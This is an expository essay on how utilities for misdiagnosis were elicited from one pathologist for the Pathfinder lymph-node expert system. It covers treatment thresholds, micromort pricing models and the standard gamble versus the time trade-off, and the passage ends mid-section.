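# Eliciting diagnostic utilities from one decision maker, and whether an expert's preferences can stand in for a typical patient's

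## A lymph-node biopsy as a decision, and what a diagnostic utility is

A diagnostic utility is a number that measures how good or bad it is, for a particular person, to have one disease and be diagnosed with another. Decision analysts, who apply the mathematics of choice under uncertainty to practical problems, use these numbers to work out which diagnosis doctors should act on when the evidence leaves several diseases possible. David Heckerman, then a student of medicine and artificial intelligence at Stanford, developed the idea in the 1980s for Pathfinder, a computer program for diagnosing lymph-node disease. Heckerman and his colleagues took all the numbers from one person, the pathologist who had also supplied the program's medical knowledge. The patients whose biopsies the program helped to read might have had quite different preferences.

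### The biopsy, the pathologist and Pathfinder

Lymph nodes are small organs of the immune system that swell in many infections and some cancers. Doctors take a biopsy when swollen nodes do not shrink on their own, or to find the cause of a lasting fever, night sweats or weight loss, according to ColumbiaDoctors' *Lymph Node Biopsy*. If they suspect a lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, they usually cut out all or part of a node because a needle may not collect enough tissue to examine, according to Fred Hutch's *Lymph Node Biopsy for Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma*.

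The tissue goes to a surgical pathologist, who examines thin sections under a microscope and sometimes orders further, more expensive tests. The pathologist then tells the patient's physician, in effect, "the patient has disease x", and the physician treats the patient accordingly. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, the book about Pathfinder, cites cancer studies in which non-specialists disagreed with lymph-node experts up to half the time. Pathologists are known to confuse infectious mononucleosis, a viral illness that clears up by itself, with Hodgkin's disease, a lymphoma that kills if untreated. The 2018 review *EBV-Positive Lymphoproliferations of B- T- and NK-Cell Derivation in Non-Immunocompromised Hosts* counts mononucleosis among the harmless conditions that pathologists most often misdiagnose, and the feared error is a diagnosis of lymphoma. Doctors can also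 mistake lymphoma for a harmless condition. *Differentiating fulminant EBV infection complicated by HLH from Lymphoma* (2023) describes a case of Hodgkin's disease that doctors first took for a harmless reaction and then for a chronic viral infection. They reached the right diagnosis about six months after the patient first came in.

Pathfinder was an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to a class of problems. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began it in 1983, and *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes how it worked. A pathologist at the microscope reported a few features of the tissue, such as how much of the section was follicles (round clusters of immune cells). Pathfinder then listed the diseases still possible, with the probability of each, and on request suggested which feature to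 look at next. In the paper's sample session, four observations left only one candidate, the early phase of AIDS. The system covered more than 60 diseases and over 130 features. Its later version contained about 14,000 probabilities that Bharat Nathwani, the project's lymph-node expert, had assessed from his own knowledge. A commercial version, Intellipath, went to practising pathologists and trainees.

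### Probability, utility and expected utility

A probability in Pathfinder is a degree of belief. If a pathologist gives Hodgkin's disease a probability of 0.1, that is how strongly the pathologist believes, given everything seen so far, that this patient has it. The pathologist doesn't need frequency data from identical biopsies to give this number. *Heckerthoughts*, a retrospective (Heckerman, 2023), suggests one way to find it. The pathologist pictures a wheel of fortune with a shaded sector and adjusts the sector's size until the wheel seems as likely to stop there as the patient is to have the disease.

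Utility measures preference in much the same way. The best outcome under consideration, such as full health, has a utility of 1, and the worst, such as immediate, painless death, has a utility of 0. To score an outcome in between, we find the gamble between best and worst that the person likes equally well. The outcome's utility is the chance of getting the best result in that gamble. For example, someone who is indifferent between a course of chemotherapy and a gamble with a 98 percent chance of full health and a 2 percent chance of death gives the chemotherapy a utility of 0.98.

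The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In decision theory, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the argument for this rule in the 1940s, and Heckerman retells it in a version by the decision analyst Ron Howard. The person replaces each outcome of each option with a gamble they like equally well, whose only possible endings are the best outcome and the worst. Adding up the chances then reduces each option to one overall chance of the best outcome. Anybody would take the option with the higher chance, and that chance is the option's expected utility.

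The argument assumes that the person ranks outcomes consistently, accepts a swap between things they like equally well, and neither likes nor dislikes gambling itself. People often break these rules, as Heckerman grants, and the theory is an account of how people should choose rather than how they do. These violations matter for diagnostic utilities because the utilities have to come from real people's answers.

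Stretching or shifting the whole utility scale doesn't change any decision. A utility of 0.98 can therefore also be written as a loss of 0.02, or 20,000 micromorts, where a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

### The diagnostic utility and the rule for choosing a diagnosis

*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013), which dates from 1988 but went online much later, applies this approach to diagnosis. For every pair of diseases, the decision maker says how undesirable it would be to have disease i and be diagnosed with disease j. The answer is the diagnostic utility U(i,j). It sums up all the consequences of that pair: life expectancy, pain from the disease and its treatment, distress to the patient and family, and financial cost. The answers form a utility table with a row for each true disease and a column for each diagnosis. Correct diagnoses lie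 on the diagonal, and errors fill the other cells.

The table is needed because some errors are much worse than others. In the 1988 paper, Heckerman compares two errors. In the first, a patient with a viral infection is diagnosed with cat-scratch disease, a bacterial illness, and takes antibiotics unnecessarily for several weeks. In the second, the pathologist mistakes a patient's Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection. Prompt radiotherapy and chemotherapy would have given this patient a 90 percent chance of a cure, but by the time serious symptoms bring the patient back, the chance has dropped below 20 percent. A score that only counts right and wrong answers gives the two mistakes equal weight.

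Those cure rates are out of date. The Canadian Cancer Society's *Survival statistics for Hodgkin lymphoma* gives a five-year relative survival of 93 percent for localized disease and 83 percent even for stage 4, the most widespread. These figures are not exactly comparable with the old ones, because five-year survival is not the same as a cure and stage 4 patients have not necessarily lost time to a misdiagnosis. Still, late treatment looks far less hopeless than it did in 1988, and anyone who filled in a utility table then would have to revise parts of it today.

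Given the table and the probabilities, the rule for choosing is short. For each possible diagnosis j, compute

EU(j) = Σᵢ p(i) U(i,j)

where p(i) is the probability that the patient has disease i and the sum runs over all the diseases. Then choose the diagnosis j with the highest EU(j). Many systems of the period used a simpler rule and picked the most probable disease. The two rules usually agree. They part when a less likely disease is much worse to miss.

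### A patient with two possible diseases

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) gives a case in which the rules can disagree. After looking at the biopsy, a pathologist puts the probability of mononucleosis at 0.9 and that of Hodgkin's disease at 0.1. Deciding whether the patient should start treatment for Hodgkin's disease now or wait for clearer signs requires a utility table. The losses in the table used here are in micromorts and are invented for illustration.

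| True disease | Probability | Diagnosis: Hodgkin's disease (treat now) | Diagnosis: mononucleosis (wait) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hodgkin's disease | 0.1 | 0 | −300,000 |
| Mononucleosis | 0.9 | −20,000 | 0 |

The zeros do not mean that a correctly treated cancer costs the patient nothing. Hodgkin's disease is bad under either diagnosis, and adding the same amount all along a row shifts both expected utilities equally, so the table shows only what a wrong diagnosis adds. The rule then gives:

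- Hodgkin's disease: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−20,000) = −18,000
- Mononucleosis: 0.1 × (−300,000) + 0.9 × 0 = −30,000

The doctors should treat this patient for Hodgkin's disease, although the odds are nine to one that the patient does not have it. "Diagnosis" here means the disease that the doctors should act on, rather than the one that the pathologist thinks most likely.

How low could the probability fall before waiting became the better choice? Write p for the probability of Hodgkin's disease, H for the harm of needless treatment and B for the benefit of prompt treatment to someone who needs it, which is the same thing as the loss from delay. Treating carries an expected loss of (1 − p)H, and waiting carries one of pB. Treating is better when

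pB > (1 − p)H, that is, when p > H/(H + B).

With the invented numbers the threshold is 20,000/320,000 = 0.0625, and the patient's 0.1 lies above it.

Physicians call this quantity the treatment threshold. The term comes from a model by Pauker and Kassirer, which *The threshold model revisited* (2018) presents with four utilities, one for each combination of treatment or no treatment with disease or no disease. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (2015) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), so it depends only on the ratio of B to H. Here the ratio is 15 to 1 and the threshold is one in sixteen. A second person whose losses were both twice as large would get the same advice. The higher the ratio, the lower the threshold. Heckerman and Nathwani remark that antibiotics may be right for a patient whose chance of syphilis is only 0.001. By the formula, that holds if missing the syphilis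 is at least 999 times as bad as taking the antibiotics unnecessarily.

Six percent is still a startlingly low threshold for chemotherapy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) notes that clinicians want to be nearly certain before they give it to a patient with a suspicious spot on the lung. The threshold seems strange partly because the two-column table allows only treating or waiting. *Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) adds a third option, a further test that settles the question but carries some risk. For the patient above, a conclusive test would be better than treating or waiting as long as its risk, discomfort and delay together amounted to less than 18,000 micromorts. Most doctors would look for such a test first, and Pathfinder's advice on which feature to examine next served the same purpose. The threshold applies when the diagnosis is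 still uncertain and no worthwhile test is left.

### Whose utilities belong in the table

Habbema's own example concerns patients who may have a clot in a deep vein. An estimated 10 percent of patients with a clot die in the short term without blood thinners and 2 percent with them, and the drugs kill an estimated 1 percent of patients who have no clot. The benefit is 8 percentage points and the harm is 1, which puts the threshold at one in nine, or 11.1 percent. Calculating it didn't require asking patients anything, because Habbema deliberately counted only short-term deaths. Two patients who cared only about short-term death and accepted the same estimates would have to agree on the threshold.

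That shortcut does not work for Hodgkin's disease. One has to weigh a smaller chance of long-term survival against the harms Heckerman and Nathwani list: the immediate ordeal of chemotherapy and radiotherapy, likely sterility, and a higher risk of other cancers later. Looking at tissue under a microscope can't show how much fertility is worth relative to a few percentage points of survival, and a person of 25 may well judge this differently from a person of 60.

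This is why the two authors call "Who is the decision maker?" the most fundamental question in assessing utilities, and answer that it is the patient. In their view, the pathologist only provides information. The rule requires both probabilities and utilities. The pathologist has the expertise to assess the probabilities, but assessing the utilities requires knowing what a given outcome would mean to the person who has to live with it, and experience in pathology doesn't provide that knowledge.

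The position is persuasive, but it doesn't match how pathologists reported their findings. Their reports named one disease, and treatment followed from the name. A pathologist who assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two diseases but must name only one has to weigh the two possible errors, and those weights are utilities, even if nobody has written them down. For pathologists to provide only information, their reports would have to give probabilities. In the 1991 book, Heckerman hoped for this change, and eventually for the patient and all the doctors involved to decide on treatment together. Heckerman and colleagues held their own program, Pathfinder, to the same standard. They found that its choice of diagnosis could change significantly when they replaced utilities suited to one patient with utilities suited to another, so they did not let it recommend a diagnosis when several diseases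 remained possible.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose the doctors treat the patient with the 0.1 chance, and it later turns out to have been mononucleosis. The patient has gone through chemotherapy, and perhaps lost the ability to have children, for nothing. Given the numbers above, nine in ten such patients will have this bad outcome. The decision was still good in the sense Heckerman uses in the 1988 paper, because it was consistent with the decision maker's preferences and with what was known at the time. A decision's quality does not determine its outcome, but people who can't foresee outcomes have no better way to get good ones in the long run than to keep making good decisions.

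The distinction affects how one should judge a diagnostic system. Heckerman and Nathwani imagine findings that justify a probability of 0.7 for Hodgkin's disease and 0.3 for mononucleosis, in a patient who has mononucleosis. If examiners score systems against the true disease, a system that reports 0.7 and 0.3 does worse on this case than one that wrongly gives mononucleosis a higher probability. Such luck tends to even out over many cases.

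Errors in the utilities do not even out in that way. Whether a decision is good depends partly on the decision maker's preferences, so a system with correct probabilities can still choose badly for the patient, and in the same direction each time, if its utility table holds someone else's preferences. Pathfinder's table held Nathwani's, and he tried to answer as though he had the disease himself. How does using someone else's utilities affect the patient and any evaluation of the system?

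## Measuring minor harms and the risk of death on one scale

Each person's answers have to fit on a single scale before their utilities can be compared with someone else's. The entries in a lymph-node utility table range from a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics to a probable death, and the expected-utility rule adds them together. Adding them requires knowing how many times worse one harm is than another, not just how the harms rank.

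For severe outcomes, Heckerman asked what probability of immediate, painless death the decision maker would accept to escape the illness and the wrong diagnosis and be healthy again. An answer of 0.3 means a loss of 300,000 micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. For two weeks of antibiotics, a plausible answer would be something like five in a million, and few people could say whether they meant five or fifty. Most people can say what they would pay to avoid the pills, so Heckerman asked about minor outcomes in dollars and needed a way to convert dollars into chances of death.

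### What goes wrong with simple willingness to pay

The amount someone would have to be paid to accept a small risk of death can't be scaled up in proportion to give a price for certain death. Suppose someone would want $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. If the price were proportional to the risk, that person would agree to be killed for $10 million. Heckerman rightly calls this conclusion absurd, although the $1,000 is a reasonable answer.

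Economists routinely do this multiplication. As *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay for Morbidity and Mortality Risk Reductions* (2024) explains, they take what people will pay for a tiny change in risk and scale it up to a whole life, assuming that willingness to pay is proportional to the change in risk. They call the result the value of a statistical life and use it to judge safety measures. The figure makes sense for that purpose. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they spend $10 million in total and prevent one death on average, but none of them has put a price on certain death.

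Asking directly about certain death is no better. *Life and Death Choices* imagines one person who hands over $1,000 to stay alive and another who lets a benefactor end their life in return for $10 billion paid to their estate. The amount people can pay to stay alive depends on what they own, and the amount they would accept to die depends on how much they care about their heirs, so neither helps much in putting a price on a course of antibiotics.

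### Howard's black pill and white pill

Ron Howard, the decision analyst whose argument for expected utility Heckerman retold, offered a better conversion in *On Making Life and Death Decisions* (1980). His model uses two imaginary pills to describe how one person prices risks to their own life. The black pill kills instantly and painlessly with probability p, and its price is the least the person would accept to swallow it. The white pill removes a risk of death p that the person already faces, and its price is the most they would pay for it.

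Both answers depend on what money can buy and what death takes away, so the model begins with a trade-off between consumption and lifespan. Let c be the amount the person consumes each year, l the number of years they have left, and L their life expectancy. The worth of that life to the person is

w = c (l/L)^η

where η describes how strongly they care about living longer. With η = 2, living 1 percent longer is worth about as much as consuming 2 percent more every year. Immediate death means l = 0 and a worth of zero.

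The model then needs the person's attitude to gambles, which Howard describes with a risk tolerance, ρ. It is roughly the sum at which someone with a normal lifespan would be indifferent to a coin flip that either raises their annual consumption by ρ or lowers it by half of ρ. On a scale where immediate death is 0 and unlimited consumption is 1, the utility of a life is

u = 1 − exp(−w/ρ).

Nobody knows how long they will live, so the model uses a mortality table to average u over the possible lifespans, and this average is U(c). Finally, the model turns a lump sum into consumption by assuming that the person buys a fairly priced annuity, which pays a fixed amount every year for life. Each dollar buys ζ dollars a year.

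For the black pill, the right payment x makes the person indifferent between refusing and accepting. Death contributes nothing, since its utility is zero, so

(1 − p) U(c + ζx) = U(c).

For the white pill, the person pays x and consumes a little less for life, or keeps the money and runs the risk:

U(c − ζx) = (1 − p) U(c).

When p is small, x is small too, and the two equations give nearly the same answer. A small payment raises utility by about ζx U′(c), where U′(c) is the gain in utility per extra dollar of annual consumption. A small risk lowers utility by about pU(c). Setting these equal gives

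x = p × U(c) / (ζ U′(c)).

The price is the risk multiplied by the small-risk value of life. Howard's base case is a 25-year-old man who consumes $20,000 a year, with η = 2, a risk tolerance of $6,000 and an interest rate of 5 percent.

| Quantity | Formula | Base case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small-risk value of life | U(c) / (ζ U′(c)) | $2.43 million |
| Economic value of life | c / ζ | $363,000 |
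| Largest acceptable risk of death, at any price | 1 − U(c) | 0.103 |

The economic value is what it would cost to buy the man's consumption for the rest of his life. It is also the most he could pay for a white pill if he were otherwise certain to die, because paying it would leave him nothing to live on. His small-risk value is nearly seven times as high. The two figures are compatible because the small-risk value applies only when he pays a few dollars at a time to remove small risks.

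The black-pill equation gives the largest risk of death the man would accept. U(c + ζx) can't rise above 1, however large the payment. His present prospects already have a utility of 0.897, so he would not accept a chance of dying above 0.103, even for unlimited wealth. Heckerman says most people find such a limit intuitive. He adds that the result assumes a person who is not suicidal and does not care how their legacy affects others, which excludes someone who would die to enrich their children.

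### Where the price stops being proportional

Heckerman puts the limit of the proportional range at a risk of about 0.001. In the base case, simple multiplication is far off at larger risks. At $2.43 million per life, it gives a price of about $250,000 for a 0.103 chance of death, but in the model no payment is enough for the man to accept that risk. For the white pill, multiplication overstates the price. It gives $363,000 at a risk of about 0.15, but the man would pay that much only to escape certain death. As the risk grows, the price he demands to accept it rises faster than the risk, and the price he will pay to avoid it rises more slowly.

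This resolves the $10 million paradox. A person who wants $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death has a small-risk value of life of $10 million, but that rate applies only to small risks. It can't be used to infer what they would take for a 10 percent risk, which they may well refuse at any price.

The rate also depends on the person's circumstances. Suppose the man's consumption doubles to $40,000 a year. If his risk tolerance also doubles, his small-risk value doubles and his largest acceptable risk stays the same. If his risk tolerance stays at $6,000, then under the formula, with American male death rates of the 1970s, his small-risk value rises roughly fivefold and his largest acceptable risk falls by about half. These changes are larger because he has more to lose by dying and an extra dollar does less for him.

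The interest rate matters because it determines how much yearly income a lump sum buys. At 5 percent, a dollar buys about 5.5 cents a year for life. With no interest, a dollar spread over some 46 years would buy about 2.2 cents a year, so compensating the man for a given risk would take about two and a half times as many dollars, and his small-risk value would be around $6 million. The largest acceptable risk would not change, because it depends only on what his present life is worth to him.

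### From dollars to micromorts

A small-risk value of $2.43 million sounds like a price for a life, and reading it that way produced the paradox. Howard preferred to quote it as $2.43 per micromort. *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* (Howard, 1989) puts the risk Americans then faced from motor vehicles at about 270 micromorts a year. At the base-case rate, the man would pay roughly $650 a year to eliminate that risk.

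A dollar answer is converted to micromorts by dividing it by the person's price per micromort. If the man would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, then at his price of $2.43, the antibiotics are as bad for him as a risk of 100/2.43, or about 41 micromorts. For someone whose price is $20, as Pathfinder's expert gave in the 1991 book, the same $100 is 5 micromorts.

Dollar answers can be converted to micromorts only while the price is proportional to the risk, which holds up to about 1,000 micromorts, or about $2,400 for the man in the base case. Worse outcomes require the direct question about death. Micromorts themselves have no such limit, because expected utility allows chances of death of any size to be added. The whole utility table can therefore be expressed in micromorts, with only the entries for mild harms converted from dollars.

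### Disability and medical decisions

Misdiagnosis can leave a patient alive but badly disabled. *On fates comparable to death* (Howard, 1984) extended the model to cover extreme lifelong disability. It adjusted length of life for quality, so that a year with a serious disability counts as less than a full year. It also supplemented micromorts, one-in-a-million chances of death, with microdisabilities, one-in-a-million chances of a given disability. Microdisabilities convert easily to micromorts. Suppose someone would accept up to a 0.4 chance of death to escape permanent blindness. A one-in-a-million chance of blindness should then be as bad to them as 0.4 micromorts, and they should pay 40 percent as much to avoid it as they would to avoid one micromort.

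In the 1989 article, Howard applied the scheme to medical care. His example is a woman whose doctors suspect an arteriovenous malformation, an abnormal tangle of blood vessels, in her brain. They propose an arteriogram, an X-ray of the vessels that has its own risks. Howard expresses each risk in one-in-a-million units and values it by what the woman would pay to avoid it. He also offered generic curves, from which a doctor could read an approximate value for a patient of a given sex, age and economic situation without a detailed interview. Using the curves replaces part of the patient's own answer with the answer expected of someone like her.

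### Smith and Keeney's model

Howard's annuity is the least realistic part of his model. It gives people the same consumption every year, and hardly anybody lives like that. Smith and Keeney (2005), in *Your Money or Your Life*, let the decision maker borrow, save and change plans as news about income and health arrives. They build on the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year at half quality as half a year. In their model, lifetime utility is

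U = Σₜ qₜ uₜ(cₜ)

where qₜ is the quality of the person's health in year t, from 0 for a state as bad as death to 1 for perfect health, and uₜ(cₜ) is the utility of what they consume that year. Health and consumption multiply each other because good health lets people enjoy what they buy. Howard's version gives every year of health equal weight. Smith and Keeney's gives more weight to the years in which the person consumes more. Because the health index can't fall below zero, their model has no room for states worse than death.

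Their example is Jack, a healthy 30-year-old professor who earns $60,000 a year. At 40 he has an even chance of tenure, which would raise his salary by $10,000. If the university turns him down, he takes a job elsewhere that pays $10,000 less than he earned before. His small-risk value of life at 30 is $8.26 per micromort. For a risk he will face at 40, the price today is $6.44 per micromort.

Those prices stop being proportional to the risk at about the same point as Howard's. At 40, Jack should want $6,494 to accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of death and should pay $6,381 to avoid one, while the proportional price is $6,435. For a 1-in-100 risk, the two sums are $71,001 and $59,498. Above a risk of 0.057, no payment is enough, and he should never pay more than about $1.1 million to remove a risk of any size at that age. The two models handle money very differently, so their agreement on the general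 shape is reassuring.

A common unit lets a patient weigh the risk of dying in surgery together with lesser harms and expenses. Suppose Jack has a knee injury that will reduce the quality of his health by 1.5 percent for life if he leaves it alone. At his small-risk rate, that loss is worth about $124,000. Surgery would cost him $20,000 in fees and lost salary, and the burden of recovery is equivalent to about $9,300 more. The operation also has a 15 percent chance of leaving him slightly worse off than before and a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing him. With these risks included, the expected cost of surgery is about $55,000, less than the loss from leaving the injury alone, so Jack should have the operation. The chance of death, 100 micromorts, accounts for only $826 of that cost, though it may be the most vivid consideration.

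Larger risks require the full model. Suppose Jack doesn't get tenure and at 41 learns that he has an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery of the brain. Surgery has a 3 percent chance of killing him and a 7 percent chance of disabling him. Without it, he faces a 10 percent chance of death and a 10 percent chance of disability at age 60. A 3 percent risk of death is 30,000 micromorts, far too many to price at the small-risk rate. Smith and Keeney calculate the expected utilities directly and find surgery slightly better, by an amount worth $35,141 to Jack. Surgery is also better when measured in ordinary QALYs, but the full model puts a dollar value on the difference and accounts for the burden of living with uncertainty. If Jack waits, he should spend more before 60 in case he dies, leaving him less to live on if he survives.

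The model's weakness is that its results depend heavily on its inputs. Halving Jack's risk tolerance for annual consumption, from $10,000 to $5,000, raises the dollar value of a healthy year from about $196,000 to $1.6 million. Doubling it to $20,000 lowers the value to about $90,000. Because this range is so wide, a single answer about risk tolerance would be a poor basis for anyone's price per micromort. Smith and Keeney recommend careful questioning and consistency checks.

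### Does a money-based unit make utilities depend on wealth?

Jack's career can also be used to test the objection that, if minor harms enter the utility table in dollars, a rich patient and a poor one may get different advice only because of their wealth. The price of a micromort does depend on wealth. At 40, Jack's is $16.70 if he gets tenure and $5.02 if he doesn't, although the value of his lifetime income differs by only about a quarter between the two cases.

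But wealth also changes what he would pay to avoid a minor harm. Smith and Keeney's formulas imply that avoiding a 1 percent loss of health for one year is worth about $4,880 to Jack at 40 if he has tenure, and about $1,470 if he doesn't. Dividing each sum by the matching price per micromort gives about 290 micromorts in both cases. The effect of wealth cancels almost completely because a richer Jack would pay more to avoid either the minor harm or the risk of death. In the model, the objection therefore fails for harms to health, provided that both dollar figures come from the same person in the same circumstances.

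The objection holds for financial costs, but it is hardly a problem there. A $5,000 medical bill is as bad for Jack as a risk of about 300 micromorts if he has tenure and about 1,000 if he doesn't. Diagnostic utilities are supposed to include the cost to the patient, and the same bill does more damage to someone with less money, so a table that ignored this difference would misrepresent Jack in both cases.

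The more serious difficulty is that people may not answer as the model requires. Jack might say he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics whether or not he has tenure, because $100 feels about right for a nuisance. The antibiotics would then count as 6 micromorts with tenure and 20 without. Suppose that missing a case of syphilis is 20,000 micromorts worse than treating it promptly. By the threshold formula, the doctors should give antibiotics when the probability of syphilis exceeds 0.0003 if Jack has tenure and 0.001 if he doesn't. A patient with a probability of 0.0005 would get the drugs or not depending on a salary unrelated to how much he dislikes taking them.

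Such an error matters most when the decision maker must weigh a minor harm against a remote chance of a grave one. It matters much less in choosing between diagnoses of Hodgkin's disease and mononucleosis, because the decision maker can state the harms of needless chemotherapy and of delay directly as chances of death.

A person's price per micromort also depends on their health. Heckerman notes that the $20 rate applied to Pathfinder's expert when he was healthy, and that the evaluation used it as an approximation for when he would be ill. A patient waiting for a biopsy result may already be ill and earning less because of it, so even the patient's own answers from a healthier year could give the wrong price.

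## Eliciting the whole utility table from one expert

Pathfinder's first utility table covered 51 diseases. A complete table needed a diagnostic utility for every pairing of a true disease with a diagnosis, or 51² = 2,601 utilities, all of which had to come from Bharat Nathwani. Heckerman expected that many questions to be tedious, and much of his procedure is designed to avoid asking them. He and Nathwani built one table for the 1988 evaluation and a larger one for a later version of the program.

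### Grouping the diseases

Nathwani first sorted the diseases into classes whose members had the same treatment and the same prognosis. A patient who has one disease in a class but is diagnosed with another still receives the right treatment, so one row and one column can serve for the whole class. The nine types of Hodgkin's disease formed one such class. Sorting the diseases into 26 classes reduced the table to 26², or 676, entries. The later version covered about 60 diseases, including ten cancers that spread to the lymph nodes from elsewhere in the body. Nathwani sorted them into 36 classes, which reduced the table from about 3,600 entries to 1,296.

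This sorting takes medical knowledge and hardly any judgement about what is good or bad for a patient, so a pathologist is well placed to do it. The classes depend on medical practice at the time. In 1988, Heckerman wrote that all nine types of Hodgkin's disease received the same treatment and that the prognosis depended on the stage (how far the disease had spread). In the 1991 book, he wrote that treatment depended on both the type and the stage. By that description, the nine types no longer belong in one class.

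Another difficulty is that the pathologist may not know the stage when naming the disease. Heckerman and Nathwani averaged over such unknown facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a case of Hodgkin's disease is as bad as a 0.2 chance of death at an early stage and a 0.6 chance at a late one, and that three patients in four are at an early stage. The entry is then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.3. Another patient could accept the three in four as a medical fact but put the two chances of death at 0.4 and 0.8. Given only the 0.3, nobody can separate the stage probabilities from the preferences. In the same book, Heckerman argues that experts give better probabilities when they consider each case separately instead of averaging in their heads, and the same is probably true of utilities.

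### From a ranking to numbers

For the first table, Nathwani began with the diagonal, where the diagnosis is correct. He ranked the classes by how bad it would be to have each disease, then assigned each one a number. About halfway through, he exclaimed, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" Assigning the numbers led him to revise the ranking significantly. Heckerman wondered whether most people would react the same way.

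One can read this episode as a success for the method, since asking for exact amounts exposed a ranking that Nathwani did not stand by on reflection. It also means that a specialist with years of experience of these diseases had no settled order of preference among them until somebody made him produce one. If his first ranking was unreliable, some of the numbers he gave only once may have been too.

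Nathwani then valued the wrong diagnoses. For each one, he picked the most similar situation he had already valued, identified what was different, and adjusted the earlier figure. In Heckerman's example, a patient with sinus hyperplasia, a harmless overgrowth in the channels of the lymph node, is diagnosed with cat-scratch disease. The patient is no worse off than with the correct diagnosis, except for several weeks of unnecessary antibiotics. Nathwani said he would pay $100 to avoid the antibiotics. Heckerman converted the $100 into micromorts and subtracted the result from the utility of correctly diagnosed sinus hyperplasia.

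Adjusting an earlier answer is quick and keeps similar entries consistent, but it also carries over any mistake in that answer. If Nathwani misjudged how bad sinus hyperplasia is and built the rest of its row on that figure, every entry in the row is wrong by the same amount, and the choice of diagnosis does not change. If he used a figure from a different disease's row, the mistake affects only some entries in the new row and can change the choice.

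In the 1991 book, Heckerman proposed a more systematic version of this step. The decision maker would draw a graph linking similar outcomes and list, for each link, how the two outcomes differ in money, pain, disability or length of life. He expected the graph mainly to remind the decision maker of things they might otherwise forget.

### A price for minor harms and a pill for major ones

Nathwani valued the minor errors in dollars, and Heckerman converted the amounts into micromorts. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani described the method for major errors in *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (1989). Nathwani imagined, for example, that he had Hodgkin's disease but his doctors had told him it was mononucleosis. A magic pill would cure him with probability 1 − p and kill him, immediately and painlessly, with probability p. He then gave the value of p at which he would be indifferent between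 taking the pill and staying as he was.

This question is a standard gamble, the usual name in medicine for finding a utility by comparing a state of health with a gamble between perfect health and immediate death. With perfect health at 1 and death at 0, the pill has an expected utility of

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.

Nathwani is indifferent between the pill and his situation, so the two have the same utility. Heckerman and colleagues put the dollar answers on the same scale, where 5 micromorts for a course of antibiotics gives a utility of 0.999995.

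The answer to the pill question covers the whole situation, including the illness itself. The loss due to the misdiagnosis is therefore that answer minus the answer for the same illness correctly diagnosed. If Nathwani answered 0.45 for Hodgkin's disease diagnosed as mononucleosis and 0.15 for Hodgkin's disease diagnosed correctly, the loss due to the error would be 0.3, or 300,000 micromorts. A mistake in either answer affects the resulting table entry.

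### The time trade-off and the rating scale

Researchers commonly use two other methods to measure the utility of health states. In the time trade-off, people say how many years of perfect health would be as good to them as a longer period in the state. If eight healthy years are worth ten years in the state, its utility is 8/10, or 0.8. On a rating scale, people mark the state on a line between death and perfect health. This is the quickest of the three methods, but people don't have to give anything up, so a mark halfway along the line doesn't necessarily mean they would accept an even chance of death to escape the state.

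The standard gamble suits a utility table best in principle. According to Torrance and Feeny, in *Utilities and Quality-Adjusted Life Years*, utilities are designed for individual decisions under uncertainty, and the standard gamble is the only one of the three methods whose questions involve uncertainty. The time trade-off involves no risk, so strictly speaking it doesn't measure utility.

In practice, the choice of question affects the utilities considerably. Stiggelbout, Kiebert and colleagues (1994), in *Utility Assessment in Cancer Patients*, interviewed 30 men who had been free of testicular cancer for at least two years. The men valued four descriptions of life after surgery. In two, the patient only had regular check-ups, and in the other two he had six months of chemotherapy first. Each description covered either two or ten years and ended in death. The average utilities were as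 follows.

| Life after surgery | Time trade-off | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check-ups, two years | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Check-ups, ten years | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Chemotherapy, two years | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Chemotherapy, ten years | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

For the two-year description with chemotherapy, the time trade-off gives a utility loss of 0.36 compared with perfect health, nearly twice the 0.19 given by the standard gamble.

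The corrected column adjusts for one cause of the gap. Most people value the next few years more than distant ones, so they mind giving up years at the end of life less than the plain ratio implies, and the time trade-off exaggerates how bad the state is. To measure this, the researchers asked how many certain years of health would be as good as an even chance between ten healthy years and immediate death. A man who valued all years equally would say five, but the average answer was 3.7. From such answers they estimated an exponent r for each man and replaced the ratio x/y with (x/y)^r. The average r was 0.74, which raises 0.64 to about 0.72, close to the corrected figure in the table.

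The standard gamble still gave slightly higher utilities after this correction, possibly because people tend to overestimate small probabilities. If a 2 percent chance of death feels like 4 percent, people refuse gambles they would otherwise accept, and the measured utility of the state they are trying to escape is too high.

Four of the men could not answer the questions about certain years of health, mostly because these seemed too hypothetical, and the researchers discarded eight time trade-off scores from three men who had misunderstood the task. Nathwani was better prepared, since he knew the diseases and worked with people trained in decision analysis, but his questions were no less hypothetical and he had many more to answer.

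### Splitting each loss into parts

For the second table, Heckerman and Nathwani found a better shortcut than adjusting earlier answers one by one. They split many of the losses into separate components: the harm of the disease when doctors treat it correctly, the harm of delaying that treatment, and the harm of a treatment the patient doesn't need. In its simplest form, the loss from having disease i with a wrong diagnosis of disease j is

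Dᵢ + Lᵢ + Tⱼ

where Dᵢ is the harm of disease i with proper treatment, Lᵢ is the harm of delay and Tⱼ is the harm of needless treatment for disease j. With a correct diagnosis, the loss is just Dᵢ.

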